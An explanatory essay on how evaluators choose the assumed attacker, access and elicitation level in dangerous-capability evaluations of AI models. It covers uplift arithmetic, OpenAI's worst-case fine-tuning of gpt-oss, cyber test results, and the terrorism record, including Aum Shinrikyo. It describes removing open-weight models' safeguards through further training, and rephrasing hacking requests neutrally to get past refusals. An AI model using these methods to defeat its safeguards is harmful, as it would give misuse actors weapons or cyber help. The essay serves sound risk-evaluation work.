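# Choosing the Threat Baseline for Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI

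## What a threat baseline is and how it changes an evaluation's verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of the most advanced models run these evaluations before release, chiefly for biological and chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, counted twelve developers that had published safety policies by April 2026. Such policies usually rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. The developer might limit a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, or keep it from public release if it crosses a high one.

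A threat baseline is the stated set of assumptions about actor, access, existing means and time horizon against which an evaluator judges a model. The actor is a misuse actor, meaning a person, group or state that would deliberately use the model to cause harm. These assumptions affect whether the evaluator finds that the model has crossed a threshold. Instructions that would make no difference to a trained virologist could matter a great deal to a biology undergraduate, and their effect could also depend on whether the undergraduate has a free weekend or a free summer. An evaluator who never writes these assumptions down still makes them by choosing particular questions, testers, volunteers and time limits.

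### Three forms of evaluation and the actor built into each

In an automated test, software gives the model questions or tasks and grades the output. The Virology Capabilities Test, a well-known example in biology, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written by virologists with doctoral-level training. In cybersecurity, a common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model with hacking tools must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden item. Automated tests are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but no human takes part, so the evaluator in effect assumes an actor who knows what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and can act on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out in its report on cyber risk that capture-the-flag exercises also give the model an explicit objective, whereas a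 real attacker works in ambiguous conditions.

Some automated evaluations specify a threat actor. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume a person with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, who can query a commercial model repeatedly and has no laboratory. But their test is stronger than that person would be, because its prompts draw on expert-curated question sets and on an automated system that applies more pressure when the model refuses. They acknowledge this and call the result a conservative bound, valid for a non-expert who has structured attack templates. A reader who misses this qualification would think the scores describe an ordinary amateur.

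In expert red-teaming, biologists or security professionals play the attacker. They question the model, look for weaknesses and judge whether its help would advance a harmful project. The assumed actor therefore has the knowledge, budget and patience of whoever the evaluator hired, and Zhang notes that results are sensitive to all three. Expert testing can overstate or understate how much the model would help an amateur. A specialist may fill small gaps in the model's answers without noticing that a beginner would have got stuck there. A biologist who has never tried to get round a model's refusals may also extract less from it than an amateur with practice.

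A human uplift trial is designed like a medical trial. The evaluator randomly assigns volunteers to work with or without the model, then compares how well the two groups do the same task. This is the only one of the three forms that directly measures what the model adds to a person's performance. But the design still implies a particular actor, someone as skilled as the volunteers who works for as long as the trial lasts, with whatever tools the organisers allow the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration of people, task, setting and model. A null result from students working for a few days is therefore weak evidence about a trained team working for several months.

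### Four parts of a threat baseline

The actor is the part of a threat baseline that most people think of, but a label such as "novice" or "well-resourced" leaves most of the actor's traits unspecified, because skill in the harmful field, skill with AI systems, money, equipment, helpers and working time can all vary separately. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares these assets to the rungs of a ladder, with the harmful outcome at a certain height. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and a model can add some of the missing ones. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges, so the explanation is more useful to a state with a nuclear industry than to a private citizen. Company policies range from fairly detailed profiles of an actor to no description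 at all.

Access is what the actor can reach, which may be a chat window with the developer's filters running, a programming interface, or the model's full set of parameters. Anyone can download, modify and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its users can train the safeguards away. Elicitation is drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, added software or further training. Access limits elicitation, since a person with only a chat window can write better prompts but cannot alter the model.

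The amount of elicitation can decide an evaluation's result. Evaluators often score a model by whether it succeeds at least once in a fixed number of tries, and Zhang asks whether five tries or a hundred better reflects what a given actor could sustain. If a model succeeds on 2% of independent tries, its chance of at least one success is about 10% with five tries and about 87% with a hundred. The higher figure is realistic only for an actor who can pay for a hundred tries and recognise the one that worked. Recognising success is often easy in hacking, where an exploit either gives access to the system or does not, and much harder in biology.

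Under Microsoft's policy, evaluators should scale their elicitation to the resources of the actors in the company's threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this approach 75% on the relevant criterion and asked for more detail on those resources. Without that detail, outsiders cannot check whether the elicitation was sufficient. Companies are also harder to compare because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, developers have no standard way of equipping a model for a cyber test.

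The counterfactual baseline is the set of tools and knowledge that the evaluator assumes the actor already has before using the model under test. It may include textbooks, a search engine, older AI models or a helpful colleague. The more the baseline includes, the smaller the model's apparent contribution. Evaluators who start from different assumptions are each measuring what Zhang calls "a delta against a different zero".

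A badly chosen baseline can also leave a trial with little to measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that volunteers without AI mostly completed the laboratory protocol, so the model had little room to help. The researchers recommend choosing a protocol that fits an explicit risk model and then adding obstacles, such as limited time, incomplete reagents or mislabelled samples. These obstacles make the trial more sensitive, but each one also changes the kind of attacker the trial represents, for example from one who can order more reagents to one who can't.

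The planning horizon is the period for which the evaluator wants the verdict to hold. It is separate from the time an actor spends on an attack, which is part of the actor's description. A developer that tests a model in March and offers it until the following spring has to allow for better prompting methods, new tools and more practised users. Rival models also improve over those months, which raises the counterfactual baseline. The developer can retest a hosted model and tighten its safeguards during that period, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, so the first verdict has to cover whatever people later do with them.

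### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is the gain in an actor's chance of success from using the model, compared with the same actor without it. Writing P for probability:

uplift = P(success with model) − P(success without model)

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the same comparison as a ratio. Statisticians have a more general version. *Orthogonal Uplift Learning with Permutation-Invariant Representations for Combinatorial Treatments* (2026), a paper on statistical method rather than AI safety, defines uplift as the expected difference in outcome between two treatments for an individual with given traits:

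τ(x; t₁, t₀) = E[Y(t₁) − Y(t₀) | X = x]

For misuse, Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected difference is the difference in probabilities above. The other symbols stand for parts of the threat baseline: x is the actor's traits, t₁ is the model with its access and elicitation, and t₀ is the counterfactual baseline. A figure for uplift is incomplete until the evaluator has specified all three and the period to which they apply. Nobody can observe the same attempt by the same person both with and without the model, so trials compare randomly assigned groups and report averages.

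Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, without reference to human performance. In their thresholds, companies add a qualifier such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift meets these descriptions.

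### One model, three actors

An example with invented figures shows how much these choices can change a verdict. Three actors attempt the same harmful task, first without an AI model and then with it.

| Actor (invented) | Success without model | Success with model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with one day | 8% | 10% | 2 points | 1.25 |
| Novice with eight weeks | 12% | 35% | 23 points | 2.9 |
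| Expert team | 65% | 70% | 5 points | 1.08 |

Suppose the developer's rule flags any success rate above 50% with the model. It flags only the expert team, which would have succeeded 65% of the time without the model. If the rule instead flags any gain of more than 20 percentage points, it flags only the novice with eight weeks. An evaluator who had tested only one-day novices would have flagged nothing under either rule, and might have reported that the model was safe to release.

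The comparison between actors also depends on whether gains are measured as a difference or a ratio. The expert team gains more than the one-day novice when measured by difference, but less when measured by ratio. If a developer publishes only a ratio, readers also can't tell whether the actor started from 8% or from 65%.

Changing the counterfactual baseline can reverse the verdict without any change to the model. If a free model already on the internet would raise the eight-week novice's chance from 12% to 20%, the baseline becomes 20%. The novice still reaches 35% with the new model, but the gain is now only 15 points, so the 20-point rule flags nobody.

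Some of these gains are much harder to detect than others. At the usual 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial would need about 50 people per group for the eight-week novice's gain, 3,200 people for the one-day novice's, and 1,400 teams for the expert team's. No evaluator could recruit that many expert teams. An evaluator worried about small gains to experts must therefore rely on red-teaming, automated tests and judgement, and should not treat a non-significant trial result as evidence that experts gain nothing.

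The table also leaves out how many actors of each kind would try and how much damage each could do. A related question, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as open, is how to weigh uplift spread across a population of novice attackers against uplift that lets a single actor carry out a large attack.

### Writing the attacker down

Nuclear security has an older practice of describing in writing the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. This official description is called the design basis threat, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it in *Design-basis threat (DBT)*. Section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the attacker's attributes, including military training, inside help, automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. US regulations have included these descriptions since 1979. The NRC reviews them regularly and requires operators to defend against the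 attackers described "with high assurance".

AI developers have no common equivalent, and there are four main views on what it should be. One is to assume the worst-credible actor, the most capable misuse actor that an evaluator cannot rule out on the evidence. Another is to plan around the likely actor, the kind that past behaviour suggests will attempt misuse during the period in question. A third, the marginal approach, is to measure from what actors can already do and ask how much the model adds. The fourth is to describe several actors explicitly and give a verdict for each. The disagreement is over which actors gain most from models, how far ahead evaluators should plan, and how the assumptions should change after a serious incident.

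## The case for assuming the most capable credible adversary

An evaluator who takes this view tests a model under the conditions that the most capable credible adversary could create. If a skilled, patient and well-funded attacker cannot get dangerous help from the model, a weaker attacker presumably cannot either, so a single test can cover both. Testing against a weak attacker does not show whether a strong one would also fail.

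The main argument for this approach is that a failed test proves very little. A success shows that a model can complete a dangerous task, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these prompts and tools, did not get it to succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats evaluation results as lower bounds on a model's ability. One of its examples is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in a cyber benchmark. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them over several attempts. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show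 that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe (quoted in Zhang).

Attackers also have more freedom than testers. A test team has until the release date to complete tasks it chose in advance. An attacker needs only one method that works, and can keep trying after release, replacing failed methods with better ones borrowed from others.

The harm may also be irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, focuses on harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whose effects would be immediate or beyond repair. Some of these harms have never happened, so evaluators can't use records of past misuse to estimate how capable the first person to cause one will be. A developer can later relax restrictions that were too cautious, but may not be able to reverse the harm if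 they were too lax.

This argument is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove an open model's safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. One such person may be enough, because whoever removes the safeguards can post the altered copy for less skilled people to download and use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

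### Matching the test to the actor's access

The more control an actor has over a model, the more the evaluator must do to imitate that actor.

| What the actor can reach | What the evaluator must supply |
|---|---|
| The developer's service, with its safeguards working | The product as customers will get it, at its most capable setting, and testers who keep trying |
| The same service, with its safeguards defeated | A version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools |
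| A service that lets customers train the model further | A non-refusing version that the evaluator has also trained on material from the harmful field |
| Downloaded or stolen weights | The same further training on a budget that matches the actor's, with no monitoring and no limit on attempts beyond the actor's hardware |

Evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals hide ability. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts score roughly 20%. After OpenAI's researchers trained the model further, it scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues explain that some of the rise came from new skill. Still, an evaluator who had tested only the released version could not have told whether the low score came from ignorance or refusal.

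Evaluators of a hosted model can have an advantage over attackers because they can use a non-refusing version and train it further, while the public has only a monitored service. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, and they cite expert opinion that determined states could already do so. An evaluator who tests a hosted model only as a service is therefore assuming that its weights will stay secure, and should say so. Even if the weights stay secure, malicious actors may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

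The testers' skill also has to match the actor's, both in the harmful field and in working with AI models. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with specialised staff.

The number of attempts also needs some care. A 2% success rate per try becomes an 87% chance over a hundred tries only if the tries are independent. In practice a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with the formula

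P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of a single try and α reflects how closely repeated tries resemble one another. If α is 1, the tries are independent. If α is 0.5 (an invented value), a hundred tries are worth only ten independent ones, and the chance of success falls from 87% to 18%.

The researchers fitted this formula to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They think a well-resourced actor could make that many attempts while privately searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing that many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The right number of attempts therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as the attacker's wealth.

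Attempting a cyberattack with AI can be very cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published prices in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One long run at attacking a simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. A hundred runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $119, although that model got less far through the network than the others. An evaluator can reasonably assume that even a hacker with little money will make a hundred attempts. The same assumption would be much less realistic for biology, where each attempt can use up reagents and weeks of laboratory work.

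### Strong elicitation on behalf of a novice

OpenAI has written much of this approach into policy. Under section 3.1 of its Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025), evaluators try to approximate the full capability that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract. They use the model's most capable settings, a version with a negligible refusal rate, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also train the model further. The company describes the aim as "the high end of expected elicitation", but treats any single result as a lower bound because elicitation methods keep improving. It may need to evaluate a model again if it later decides to release the weights or let customers train the model. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in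 May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation.

The actor in OpenAI's biological threshold is much weaker than this elicitation suggests. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI therefore assumes an actor who can elicit nearly all of the model's capabilities but has little expertise in the relevant field.

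The actor who can extract the most from a model isn't always the one who gains the most from it. A state laboratory might obtain excellent answers and learn little from them. A verdict on a strong attacker therefore also covers weaker ones for what they can extract from a model, but not for uplift, because a novice may gain far more than an expert team. An evaluator who wants to assume the worst should assume great skill with AI systems and then consider several levels of skill in biology or hacking.

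### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical knowledge, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's most effective internal training techniques to produce one altered version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

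The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below its High threshold. If the altered model did no better than o3, they could infer that gpt-oss would stay below the threshold even after an attacker modified it. In biology, they also compared the altered model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what was already public.

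The biology version did well on written knowledge but worse on practical laboratory problems. The table compares it with human experts, using baselines from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A "strong expert" is one at the 80th percentile.

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
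| Multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Finding faults in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert |
| Finding faults in unpublished protocols that experts had used themselves | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below a strong expert |

In the research paper, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The model card, which covers the release version, shows o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The altered model was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most tests another open model already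 scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the extra training.

Further training achieved little in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, and according to the model card it scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional-level set. Neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. None of the several other elicitation methods the researchers tried added more than four points. Most of the failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches.

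OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released the weights. The study is good evidence about what an attacker with roughly this budget could have done in mid-2025, because OpenAI's researchers were probably better at training models than almost any such attacker. The researchers note that they may still have fallen short because their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

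OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method as outside reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent. One of the urgent recommendations it declined was to use stronger scaffolding in all the evaluations, which OpenAI expected to bring limited gains. It may have been right, but a worst-case study is supposed to test such expectations.

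Attackers can now download more capable open models than the study describes. In its July 2026 tests, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' full ability, so an evaluator who assumes the worst should expect a capable attacker to get somewhat better performance from them.

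AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the main figures. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading US models did so on 20.

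These networks differ from the ones OpenAI used and have no active defenders, so the scores are not directly comparable. Even so, every model an attacker could download in 2025 failed on simple simulated networks, while one available now sometimes completes a long attack. Much of this progress may have come from better planning and tool use, which developers also want for ordinary commercial work.

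The AISI and CAISI results cover only cyber capabilities. In biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists laboratory troubleshooting, which was the main weakness of gpt-oss, among the tasks on which models now outperform experts with doctorates. But this finding concerns leading models in general and does not establish that open models have reached that level.

### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

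Because the study states the attacker's budget and skills, outsiders can argue about them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require this kind of openness. Developers who use evaluations to show that a model is safe should publish every important assumption behind those evaluations, along with their reasons, and let independent experts review both.

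Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind any test of an existing model. The first is that the evaluators have considered every route to harm that an attacker could find. The second is that the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks they replace, which nobody can safely run. The third is that the evaluators have adequately elicited the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could potentially justify all three for misuse by people, though this would be hard if the attacker is a state. In their companion paper, they consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes or elicit too little.

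A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if nobody could carry out the dangerous task with a model that fails the proxy. The gpt-oss result on laboratory protocols is reassuring about an attacker who would depend on the model to find faults in an experiment, but much less so about one who has an experienced laboratory technician and needs the model for something else. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless proxies for important steps.

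Developers also use evaluations to predict when future models will become dangerous, by looking for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that they expect to appear first. This works only if the precursors are necessary for the dangerous ability and appear early enough before it for evaluators to notice and respond. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet justify either assumption rigorously. They also point out that forecasters have no track record of predicting the abilities of future models. They are more optimistic about tracking the inputs to new models, such as computing power, data and design changes, provided developers report them honestly.

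Besides disclosure, Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to be able to halt development if a developer's justifications are inadequate. Since they believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, a strict version of this rule would stop much of present-day AI development. Readers who find the rule too drastic can still accept the case for disclosure, which doesn't depend on it. Barnett and Thiergart recognise that disclosure has a smaller drawback, since a developer may have to withhold details that would alert attackers to new methods.

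### Deciding who is still credible

Assuming the most capable credible adversary is difficult because "credible" has no natural limit. An evaluator can always imagine slightly more money, another expert or an extra month, and the evidence will rarely rule out any one of these. Eventually the imagined attacker is a state with its own weapons laboratories, which might succeed with the help of any model or without one. If the developer's rule flags any model with which the assumed attacker would succeed, it will flag every model. The evaluation then no longer helps the developer decide which models need stronger safeguards, and legitimate users lose access for no clear gain in safety.

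Developers already find it hard to rule out some thresholds. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that "a clear rule-out of the next capability threshold" might soon be hard or even impossible with current methods. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework.

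These statements don't show that either company assumed too strong an attacker. The models may have been close to the thresholds, or the tests may have become too easy to separate one level of ability from the next. Anthropic's wording already limits the attacker, since "moderately-resourced" excludes the richest state programmes. Assuming a weaker attacker would have made it easier to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, but the model would have been just as useful to the stronger attackers excluded.

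Defenders of the worst-credible approach can reply that evaluators should set a limit, publish it and justify it. The gpt-oss study shows how this might work. It excludes attackers who could build a comparable model themselves, with good reason, since they would have little need for OpenAI's. Barnett and Thiergart similarly note that sophisticated actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend heavily on eliciting help from a model that is no better than their own staff. But they add that even a fairly weak model could be worth the effort if it let an attacker automate work on a very large scale.

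Zhang compares a written description of the adversary to the pre-analysis plans that medical researchers file before a trial. A developer that fixes the adversary's budget, skills and number of attempts before testing cannot quietly choose a weaker adversary after seeing a bad result. It still has to show that its testers got at least as much capability out of the model as the chosen adversary would.

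A cut-off is harder to justify when the attacker is a state. Barnett and Thiergart note that the most capable states classify information about their abilities, and that public sources support only limited inferences. Without government help, a private developer may therefore be unable to defend the cut-off it chooses for state attackers.

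## The case for planning around the actors most likely to try soon

Outsiders know little about state weapons programmes, but criminals and terrorists have left a long public record of attacks, trials and failures. An evaluator who plans around the likely actor starts by using that record to learn what kinds of people have attempted serious harm, what they wanted and which tools they chose. The evaluator then considers what such people would do with the model over the next year or so.

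Supporters of this approach can argue that specialist testers are scarce, and that imitating a state laboratory leaves them less time to test for the fraudsters, hackers and bombers who are much more likely to use the model. They can also argue that evaluators can check a near-term forecast. A developer that expects criminals to use its model mainly for writing malicious code can compare this forecast with its own misuse reports a year later, but nobody can run the same check on a claim that some state might eventually build a new weapon with a model's help.

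Such checks work better for common events than for rare ones. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack next year at 1%, and another puts it at 5%. A year without an attack would barely help anyone choose between them, since the first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second 95%. Forecasters can improve quickly at predicting fraud, but for bioterrorism they have to rely on understanding why so few people attempt it and why they fail.

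### From what a model can do to what attackers would use

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, make this argument for cybersecurity in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They start from the usual steps of a risk assessment, which are to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark score identifies a hazard and gives some idea of how often a model could produce it, but it doesn't show whether attackers would adopt the capability or how much harm they would do with it.

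Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. The FBI found no notable increase in reported attacks in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. This suggests that the work of writing emails was not what limited phishing. Some scammers may make their emails obviously suspicious so that only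 the most gullible people reply. If so, tests of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology.

For a case study, the researchers wrote 100 requests for help with small tasks that hackers perform, such as searching a computer for stored passwords. They used neutral language, as a cautious attacker might, and tried the requests on three leading models of 2024. The table shows how often the models complied with these requests and with openly criminal ones from an existing benchmark.

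| Model | Complied with openly criminal requests | Complied with neutral requests | Answered neutral requests correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 90% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. The models helped attackers learn and apply known techniques faster, but they did not greatly reduce costs, multiply the number of targets or let a complete beginner carry out a whole attack. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were dangerous hacking assistants whose safeguards hardly worked.

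This rating is a judgement. The framework has no weights or numerical scale, so another assessor could consider the same factors and reach a different conclusion. The models are also long out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would be more concerned if an open-weight model without safeguards gave much more accurate answers, or if someone released tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has completed a long simulated network attack, which suggests such automation is much closer than in January 2025. Because they stated their conditions in advance, readers can see that the old rating needs revising without rejecting the method.

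### Why terrorist groups rarely innovate

Terrorists are selective about their tools too. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, describes most terrorist groups as conservative organisations for which mistakes can be fatal. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes money and embarrasses the group, and the experiments needed to develop it may attract the police. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

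Terrorist groups adopt new technology once it is widely available and others have shown that it works. Islamic State used ordinary social media more effectively than most governments did at the time. The Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab in 2023. CSIS expects terrorists to adopt AI in the same way, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results. It expects the largest effects in areas such as propaganda and recruitment, and a modest increase in the competence of less skilled attackers.

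A forecast like this affects which harms an evaluator tests for, as well as which actors. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that AI developers should treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. He wants them to hire specialists in conventional weapons and to consider how likely each threat is as well as how much harm it could do. Existing policies can leave such attacks out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, focuses on harm to thousands of people, so it would probably not cover an attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168.

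Brobst believes that better information can overcome the incompetence and poor logistics that cause many attacks to fail. He compares Oklahoma City with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed far fewer people, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the Oklahoma City attackers also had military training and a much larger bomb, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information. CSIS is more sceptical, pointing out that many attackers fail because of stress, inexperience or carelessness, which AI cannot eliminate. An evaluator can learn a lot by checking whether a model gives accurate instructions if Brobst is right, but if CSIS is right, this test will overstate what an untrained attacker could do.

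Most terrorist groups have also shown little interest in massive biological attacks. They usually want political change and depend on supporters whom an epidemic might kill. CSIS is more worried about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake, and it thinks even a small chance of catastrophe justifies continued vigilance.

The historical record of biological terrorism is short. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. The 1984 attack, by a religious group in Oregon, gave 751 people food poisoning and killed nobody. *Anthrax revisited* reports that al-Qaida allegedly tried to develop anthrax weapons in the 1990s, and that US officials in Afghanistan concluded in 2001 that the efforts had failed. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, the only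 successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen was the mailing of anthrax letters in the United States in 2001. Investigators attributed it to a government bioweapons researcher who had taken the material from his own laboratory.

### Aum Shinrikyo's two weapons programmes

The largest known biological weapons programme outside a government belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided to hasten it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts the programme's history. It draws on Danzig and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which researchers interviewed leading members, some of them on death row. The cult had money, buildings and several scientifically trained members, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

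The cult's biological work began in 1990 with botulinum toxin and later turned to anthrax. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of leaving a trail, and it probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. It produced huge quantities of liquid anyway. Mice exposed to the first product stayed healthy, as did a member who nearly drowned in a production tank. The cult still sprayed the liquid from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two US naval bases, apparently without harming anyone.

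The cult's homemade sprayers also worked badly. Bleek thinks any one of several problems would probably have been enough to cause the failure. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members and spread it effectively. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people have claimed.

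The cult's chemists did better. They made sarin, a nerve agent, which the cult used in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary and the 2011 study's lead author, as saying that biological work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief scientist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, according to a list of its leaders on the Federation of American Scientists website. He reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university.

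Even the successful attacks depended partly on luck. In Matsumoto, the cult tried to kill the judges in a legal dispute, but the wind shifted. As Fox News reported, the judges survived and eight people died in a nearby apartment building.

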